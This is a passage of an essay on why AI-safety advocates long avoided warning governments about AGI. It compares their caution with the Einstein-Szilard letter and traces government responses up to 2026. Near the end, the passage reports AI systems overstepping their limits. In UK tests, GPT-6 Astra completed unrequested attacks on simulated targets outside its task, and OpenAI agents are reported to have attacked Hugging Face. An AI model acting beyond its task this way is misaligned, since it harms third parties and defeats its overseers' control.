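Advocates stayed away from governments partly for fear of an arms race, but many also thought there was little to gain from talking to them. *Why don't governments seem to mind*, a forum post about official indifference to companies that openly tried to build AGI, reported that one explanation offered by readers was that governments are "dramatically incompetent". MIRI, which was mainly looking for researchers, may never have needed a policy of avoiding ministers.

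It is consistent, if a little odd, to think that governments are too incompetent to regulate AI but capable enough to win a race to build it. A government can pay a laboratory to go faster without understanding much about its work, but may need more expertise to write good rules for it. Someone who held both beliefs would see a lot of risk in talking to governments and hardly any benefit.

Embarrassment also kept some advocates quiet. According to the LessWrong post *Our current big stupid*, advocates considered it "gauche" to ask governments to make dangerous AI illegal, and were unprepared when the public turned out to be somewhat receptive. In the discussion of Grace's essay, a researcher who had left MIRI for academia in about 2017 remembered hearing people call colleagues who worked on AI regulation delusional for thinking that countries could coordinate. One of the people who ran LessWrong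 disagreed that coordination had been hard to raise, and said people suggested it all the time.

Some people had been talking to governments all along. Altman did so in his 2015 blog post on regulation, which some of the advocates had read in draft. Musk warned a meeting of American state governors about the danger in 2017, more than a year after helping to launch OpenAI. By then, reports by the US National Science and Technology Council had also touched on the subject, so at least some officials had encountered the idea. Neither Altman nor Musk seems to have concluded from OpenAI's founding that discussing AGI with governments was unwise, though both had an interest in thinking well of the company they had helped found.

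### Did the laboratories cause the caution?

Tomasik's friend voiced the fear of alerting governments two years before OpenAI existed, so OpenAI cannot have created it. DeepMind already existed, but neither Tomasik nor his friend is known to have drawn any lesson from it. People in these early discussions used examples from military rivalry, and their reasoning did not depend on the example of any company.

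In the discussion below Grace's essay, at about the end of 2022, one commenter clearly connected OpenAI with the danger of persuading governments. The commenter was nervous about any strategy that relied on convincing the public or people in government, because it seemed easier to grasp how important AI would be than how dangerous it was. Their examples of people who had been persuaded and then made serious mistakes included OpenAI's founders, who had hoped to protect the world by giving AGI to everyone. The commenter suggested that similar confusion could lead someone to start an organisation to reduce the risk and end up increasing it.

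In the same discussion, the member of the LessWrong team wrote that outsiders certainly could come to recognise the danger, but that many who did seemed to start working on making AI more powerful. Michael Nielsen had earlier worried that the warnings had helped to create the laboratories, but he was discussing the record of effective altruism, not whether to approach governments.

Few sources from before 2023 give the founding of the laboratories as a reason for staying away from governments. Most sources that connect the two do so in hindsight. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the field tried to work quietly to avoid starting a race towards superintelligence. It adds that "in hindsight, this wasn't paranoid", because Bostrom's book had partly motivated OpenAI's founding. The article uses OpenAI as evidence that the caution was reasonable, not as the cause of that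 caution.

In the spring of 2023, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum recalled having been "slightly against" talking to governments about AGI before ChatGPT, for fear that their interest would bring investment and shorten the time left. The writer gave no sign that the early history of DeepMind or OpenAI had inspired this worry. The race that followed ChatGPT had completely changed the writer's mind, and talking to governments now seemed one of the best options available, because silence had become less useful. Campos had similarly said that his own advice would no longer apply once governments were paying attention.

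People probably made the connection in private more often than the published record shows. Anyone who thought it dangerous to draw attention to AGI had a reason not to write about it, and Tomasik consulted people privately before he posted anything. Others may have shared Ngo's fear of alienating OpenAI, and so been reluctant to call its founding a disaster. But Campos and the 2017 thread's author were willing to publish the fear itself, and a real example would have strengthened their arguments. The simplest explanation is that they didn't have one in mind. The foundings may have reinforced some people's caution, especially towards the end of 2022, but there is little evidence that they caused it.

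The laboratories did encourage silence in another way, because advocates had allies there whom they did not want to lose. Alexander and Byrnes worried about turning AI researchers against the people who cared about safety, and Grace reported that Yudkowsky had worried that spreading fear would alienate the top laboratories. According to the member of the LessWrong team, Yudkowsky had apparently also thought for a long time that it was good for DeepMind to have a monopoly on AGI development. Someone who hoped that DeepMind or OpenAI would handle AGI responsibly had a reason not to ask governments to interfere, even if they had never regretted helping to start either company.

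## Whether the lesson about founders applies to states

Advocates who avoided governments were predicting how officials would react to a warning. To base that prediction on the history of DeepMind and OpenAI, they would need an argument like this:

1. Warnings about AGI led founders to build it.
2. States react to warnings as founders did.
3. States have more money than founders, and more dangerous rivals.
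4. So warning states is likely to do more harm than warning founders did.

### Founders and ministers

The history supports only a weak form of the claim about founders. Hassabis and Legg already wanted to build AGI, and Bostrom's book mainly gave Musk and Altman a reason to care who built it first. If states reacted the same way, a warning would strengthen an ambition or a rivalry they already had. This is still worrying, because the United States and China already have strong ambitions and a strong rivalry.

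But a government has options that founders lacked. In 2015 Altman could write blog posts, give money to researchers or start a laboratory, but he could not make Google stop. He wrote that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and he, at least, could not. An American president who hears the same warning can license laboratories, tax large training runs, send in inspectors or close a project down. The president cannot do any of this in China, so the argument that AI is inevitable still has some force, but less than it had for Altman.

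Founders also selected themselves, since only people unusually keen to build AGI started companies to do it, and hardly anyone becomes a government minister for that reason. One LessWrong commenter thinks the advocates might have done better with soldiers than with Silicon Valley, because soldiers are used to thinking about adversaries and fewer of them like the idea of machines replacing people. But a briefing given to one part of a government can spread to others. If an advocate briefs the minister for consumer safety, the briefing can end up at the defence ministry, where someone's job is to consider what an enemy would do with AGI.

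The point about money was stronger in 2022, when Siméon Campos thought France could spend $50 billion, 250 times his guess at the cost of the largest training run. The same sum would add only 7% to what the four big American technology companies planned to spend on data centres and other capital goods in 2026, though the comparison is rough because much of that spending is not for AGI. States can also contribute things that are hard to buy, such as secret data and quick permission for power stations, and they may be able to give companies orders. *AI #157*, an issue of a newsletter on AI, discusses whether the Pentagon could force a company to supply customised models. Its author thought nobody knew, because no company had ever refused and the government had never tried to order it.

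Rivalry between states is more dangerous than rivalry between companies, since a state that falls behind may fear for its survival. But states can sign treaties and inspect one another's facilities, while companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law.

A state can also classify research. If Daniel Kokotajlo had left a secret government laboratory instead of OpenAI, he might have gone to prison for speaking out. Outside researchers also could not have checked the laboratory's safety work. A government that took control of AGI to make it safe could therefore silence or exclude some of the people most likely to notice if it was unsafe.

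### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

The obvious historical comparison is the letter about atomic bombs that the physicist Leo Szilard initiated and Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret because he saw its military uses. After German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, he tried to persuade other physicists to keep quiet about what it might lead to.

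According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its finding on 22 April 1939 that fission released enough neutrons to make a chain reaction possible. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office began a nuclear project immediately after. Katja Grace studied this history for MIRI seven years before her essay on slowing down AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her findings, including that Joliot-Curie's publication caused several world powers to start weapons programmes. These governments learned of the possibility from published science, without needing a worried adviser to tell them.

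The American government heard from worried scientists too. Szilard had first wanted to warn Belgium against selling uranium from the Congo to Germany. In the letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, Einstein urged the United States to stockpile uranium ore and begin its own work, according to Time. The economist Alexander Sachs took the message to the White House on 11 October. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017), Sachs began with nuclear power and medicine and then turned to bombs. He said that people would one day release this energy and that nobody could prevent it. Roosevelt replied, "What you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up." In his email to Musk 76 years later, Altman also wrote of a technology that nobody could stop and a rival who must not get it first.

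Roosevelt responded to the warning by appointing a committee, which spent $6,000 on its first research, according to Blank's *Before there was Oppenheimer there was Vannevar Bush* (2023). By early 1941 the committee had decided that atomic bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to arrive soon, the historian Alex Wellerstein wrote in *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014). The warning would be strong evidence for keeping quiet if it had led straight to the Manhattan Project.

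The push came from Britain, where a similar committee, MAUD, had found that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought. When the US government did not respond to its report, the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over to find out why. He found that the head of the American committee had filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence then argued for a serious effort. Vannevar Bush, who was organising wartime research, took over the work late in 1941, and by the end of 1942 the United States had a real bomb programme. Ord puts American spending at about $15 million in the three years before the major commitment and $1.8 billion, 120 times as much, in the three years after.

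The museum has "no doubt" that Einstein's letter was vital. Wellerstein doubts that much would have changed without it, partly because Roosevelt had already heard about fission. The navy had too. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's 1945 account, a colleague of Enrico Fermi approached the navy in March 1939. Fermi then met navy representatives, who only asked him to keep them informed. Wellerstein's view fits the two lost years better. According to another page by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, too, the United States took charge only after the British report.

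Warnings can still move states, and the British effort also began with one. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists, were alarmed that German scientists might be thinking along the same lines. They felt it was their duty to inform the British government, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, and their paper led to the MAUD committee. The committee's findings moved the Americans because they showed that a bomb was within reach, whereas Einstein's more general warning had brought only $6,000 in American government funding. If AGI is similar, governments will respond much more to evidence that somebody can build it soon than to philosophical arguments about what it might do.

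Much of the story supports the advocates' fears. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on Szilard and the later missile race, notes that Germany decided against its own Manhattan Project in 1942, so the Americans spent most of the war racing a rival that had dropped out. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. The scientists also lost control of what they had helped to start. Britain would not let Frisch and Peierls sit on the committee they had prompted, and the American authorities refused Einstein a security clearance. In 1945 Szilard organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan, but it did not reach President Truman before Hiroshima.

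But the letter is a poor test of warnings that ask for restraint, because Szilard and Einstein wanted the government to start work. In an essay for TIME in March 2023, Yudkowsky asked governments to shut down the largest AI training runs and cap the computing power anyone could use, with no exceptions for their own armed forces. An official could ignore or twist that request, but starting a Manhattan Project for AI would violate it.

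An atomic bomb is mainly a danger to its owner's enemies, whereas AGI that nobody can control would endanger the country that built it. A government that believed the whole warning would therefore have a reason to stop that Roosevelt lacked. The nearest equivalent in the 1940s was the worry that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could reassure themselves with calculations, but nobody has a comparable calculation for AGI.

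Ord warns against treating the atomic bomb as a guide to other technologies, partly because the countries developing AI are not on the brink of total war and companies do much of the work. If every government had ignored fission in 1939, no private firm would have built a bomb by 1945, but governments that ignore AGI leave it to companies that are already trying to build it.

### What governments did from 2016

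In October 2016 the White House's National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council described the fear that superintelligent machines might escape human control, citing work by MIRI and Bostrom's institute. It accepted the view of most private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that the long-term concern "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that, whether or not the fears were justified, the government should do almost the same things in the near term, such as dealing with existing safety and privacy problems. President Obama discussed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with WIRED the same year.

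Other people in power heard the warning and also did little about it. In her memoir of the 2016 election, Hillary Clinton wrote that she came home from each visit to Silicon Valley more alarmed about AI, and that her staff feared she would start talking about "the rise of the robots" in Iowa. In 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, reported that most computer scientists thought claims of an existential threat from AI were "at best uninformed". The group saw no sign of a revolution in AGI to match the one in ordinary AI.

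The armed forces' advisers looked at AGI in 2017 and did not recommend a race, which is some evidence against the fear of alerting governments. But they did not believe AGI was near, so the episode shows how a state reacts to a warning it rejects, while the advocates feared what a state would do if it believed only part of the warning.

Governments gradually began to take AGI more seriously after ChatGPT. In the spring of 2023, a reporter at a White House briefing quoted Yudkowsky and asked about the fear that everyone on Earth would die, and other journalists struggled not to laugh. That November, Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States announced safety institutes to test such systems.

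These institutes gave the governments more ability to inspect AI, but no more power to forbid it. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The public learned something important about the model only later that month, when Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, reported on its tests of a pre-release version with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an attack nobody had asked for, on simulated targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs.

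The clearest call for a state race came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In its annual report, the commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, partly through long-term contracts with AI and data-centre companies. Campos had feared something very similar. The commission's main concern was competition with China, which it knew about independently of Bostrom.

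At least one person from a safety team also argued for an American push. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked in OpenAI's group on controlling superintelligence, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected the American government to take charge of AGI and wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. Like OpenAI's founders, he understood the problem of control and still wanted his side to win. A commenter on *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* thought China's rulers at the time had remarkably little interest in AGI and were more likely to fear a race than welcome one. Another objected that Aschenbrenner had ignored international coordination. If both governments took AGI seriously enough to worry about its safety, they might also see the case for an agreement.

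By September 2026 the United States and China were at least willing to talk about AI. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two countries would have to talk before they could agree on limits, though talks alone do not slow AI development.

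On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps*, 2026), but no court can enforce it. The same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). An intelligence chief might use such a post to watch the companies or to race China.

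| Date | Response | Direction | Main prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | White House report sets the long-term concern aside | Neither | General progress in AI |
| 2023 | Bletchley summit and safety institutes | Mild restraint | ChatGPT, with help from the advocates |
| 2024 | Commission calls for a state AGI programme | Acceleration, as advice only | Rivalry with China |
| September 2026 | US–China dialogue | Neither yet | Rivalry and fear of accidents |
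| September 2026 | White House Accord | Restraint, if the companies keep to it | Alarming incidents and company leaders' appeals |

The last column of this table is a judgement, because governments rarely act for one reason. But the order of events strongly suggests that products caught officials' attention. Advocates had published much the same arguments since Bostrom's book appeared in 2014, with little visible effect on policy for eight years. Britain held a summit within a year of ChatGPT's release. Ignorance of the arguments was not the main obstacle even in Washington in 2016.

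The advocates had more influence on what officials thought about once they were paying attention. A summit called because of a popular chatbot might easily have been about jobs or copyright. A commenter on *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), a LessWrong question, credited twenty years of groundwork with getting respectable people to discuss extinction. The commenter mentioned sympathetic newspaper articles, well-known signatories and Britain's spending on AI safety, which another reader called the biggest win to date.

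By 2026 AI companies were giving many of the warnings themselves. Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI in September. By that month a senator was also investigating OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Officials could now learn how powerful these systems were from events and from the companies, so advocates could hardly have kept it from them by staying silent.

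### Ngo's warning

Richard Ngo still thinks that trying to make the American government take AGI much more seriously is one of the four most prominent mistakes the field is making. He thinks these efforts are likely to repeat the mistakes the field made with the AI labs.

The comparison is more convincing when Ngo describes how advocates already deal with governments. In *What just happened?* he mentions safety advocates in Washington who have worked on making it easier for AI researchers to get American visas. He has also talked to several people in AI governance who are considering starting a Europe-wide AI project because they like European values. This is OpenAI's founding argument applied to a continent instead of a company. It comes from people in the advocates' own field, not from ministers who misunderstood a briefing.

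Ngo also dislikes how advocates talk about China. He says they often assume that the United States and China will race because each seems to have an incentive to, and then look for ways to make the race safer. This makes racing sound normal and trust sound naive. If he is right, the danger of briefing an official depends greatly on whether the advocate describes the race as already decided.

This view reflects a distrust of anyone who seeks power in order to do good. Ngo thinks the most important lesson of the last decade is how AGI companies captured "AI safety", and a government with its own AGI programme could presumably capture it too. He is more enthusiastic about the people campaigning to pause AI than about the rest of the field, although he doubts that they can reliably tell which policies would lead towards dictatorship. He therefore seems to object to seeking influence by persuading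 the state that AGI is enormously important, rather than to every public demand for restraint.

A reply to Ngo argues that drawing the American government's attention to AI is probably not a mistake, because governments are among the few checks on companies that don't want to slow down. Its main example is xAI. An agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to stop at some dangerous threshold would do little good if xAI or Meta carried on. At the time of the reply, California's main law on advanced AI required xAI to follow its own safety framework, which the reply calls primitive, but not to pass a government test. Advocates could try to shame such a company or hire away its staff, but only a government could shut it down.

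The same reply is sceptical of relying on trust between countries. The United States and the Soviet Union did not sign their first treaty limiting nuclear tests until 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Anthropic had also hoped that its good example would lead companies to compete to be the safest. Other companies did adopt safety policies, but Anthropic's example did not restrain xAI.

Akash makes a related argument in *Akash's Shortform*, that many people who work on governance inside the laboratories should consider leaving for government work. He thinks competition leaves them little room to act in the laboratories, and that their colleagues have already thought a lot about AGI. Governments, he says, are still unsure what to do, so a well-informed person may have more effect there. This uncertainty also concerns Ngo, because an undecided government could still choose to race.

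Both sides would find it easier to agree if they considered how much officials already know. Let *q* be the chance that a government will learn how powerful AGI could be even if advocates say nothing. Suppose a warning has a 30% chance of starting a race when it tells the government something it would not otherwise have learned, and a 10% chance of producing effective restraint in any case. Then

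added chance of a race = (1 − *q*) × 30%,

while the added chance of restraint stays at 10%. All these numbers are made up. If *q* was 20% in 2014, a warning would have added 24 percentage points to the chance of a race, and silence would have been wise. If *q* is 95% now, it adds only 1.5 points and speaking is better. If a race would do as much harm as restraint would do good, the two balance when *q* is about two-thirds.

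A warning could also make an already interested government race harder. Ngo could reasonably say that this is what he fears, and a government that knows AGI is powerful but has not decided how much to spend could still end up spending far more. But such a government already knows the part of the message that tempts it to race. The 2024 commission wanted a Manhattan Project without any prompting from people worried about control. If advocates had withheld the warning, the commission would have been left with only the companies' promises and the fear of China.

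*Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* predicts that governments will notice the military uses of AGI and take some control of the projects, whatever the companies want. ("ASI" is another term for superintelligence.) Officials would then help decide how to align the systems and what to use them for. If this prediction is right, governments will get involved whether or not the advocates talk to them, but the advocates can still affect whether the officials making these decisions have thought about the danger.

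The case against approaching governments is strongest for certain requests. Asking for a national AGI programme with good safety standards is dangerous because the state may build the programme and drop the standards, as companies have done. Asking a government to require outside tests for every laboratory, including its own, carries less of this risk. An official could still conclude from the request that the state should build AGI, but the advocate would not have recommended it.

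### What silence cost

The 2023 LessWrong question concerned a different failure. Its author, a reader for ten years, asked why the advocates had not spent the 2010s preparing for when the world began to listen. They could have had media training, simple explanations, policy staff and proposals ready. The author thought twenty years was long enough to train a generation of officials. Instead, people were asking in April 2023 how to explain the danger to the public.

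The author admitted that much of this was obvious only in hindsight, and several people defended the advocates in replies. One pointed out that the alignment community had been tiny until the year before, and that voters cared far more about the economy and health care. The same person argued that any media plan would have gone out of date every couple of years, and that computer scientists with no gift for persuasion were the wrong people to write it. Some people had prepared anyway. Jason Matheny, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, helped lead the task force that wrote the American government's AI research plan in 2016, and in 2018 he founded a think tank on technology and security. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said he moved much of his time from technical work to outreach in 2022, after noticing how anxious well-connected people were becoming even before ChatGPT.

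Others accepted part of the criticism. A volunteer organiser who had spent over two years building an introductory website said that the movement had badly neglected basic preparation, that it had more thinkers than doers, and that the thinkers had sometimes discouraged people from trying to reach a wide audience. A researcher at an industry laboratory had expected the advocates' demands to grow gradually as more people were persuaded. He would have wanted some "huge asks" ready if he had foreseen how suddenly the attention would come.

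This lack of preparation may be the most harmful practical effect of the earlier caution. In 2023 officials were looking for something to do, and it is easier to give them a prepared law than to write one while they wait. Better preparation might have produced stronger institutes or a requirement to test models before release. It might also have made no difference, since governments facing powerful companies and a foreign rival often choose the mildest proposal available. Advocates were unprepared partly because they feared a race, but also because many had expected AI to improve so abruptly that politics would have no time to matter, so they put their effort into technical work.

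The advocates also lost some trust by keeping quiet. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that people who knew about the danger had deceived the world by understating it for political reasons. Another agreed that many of them, including people at MIRI, had deliberately tried to keep AI risk from becoming a major political issue, but pointed out that officials and journalists had been discussing it in public for years. An official who learns that experts hid their real opinion has reason to wonder whether they are hiding anything else.

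Speaking early also has drawbacks. In mid-2023 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that the warnings had succeeded too soon. If AGI was more than ten years away, the politicians who had staked their reputations on it would look foolish by 2028, and nobody would listen when the real danger came. Readers replied that AI would keep doing impressive things in the meantime, so people would not dismiss it. They have been right so far, and the incidents of 2026 have made it harder to call the warnings a false alarm.

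Some people now try to keep attention away from AGI in another way, by dismissing it as hype in the hope of bursting the investment bubble. In the discussion below *What just happened?*, a commenter asked whether the advocates should do the same and refuse to talk publicly about superintelligence, but thought they should not. Another replied that they should say true and important things, not hide their views for strategic reasons, and avoid founding companies that make AI more powerful. An advocate who followed this advice in 2010 could have told ministers everything he believed about AGI, but would have had reason to hesitate before introducing Hassabis to Thiel.
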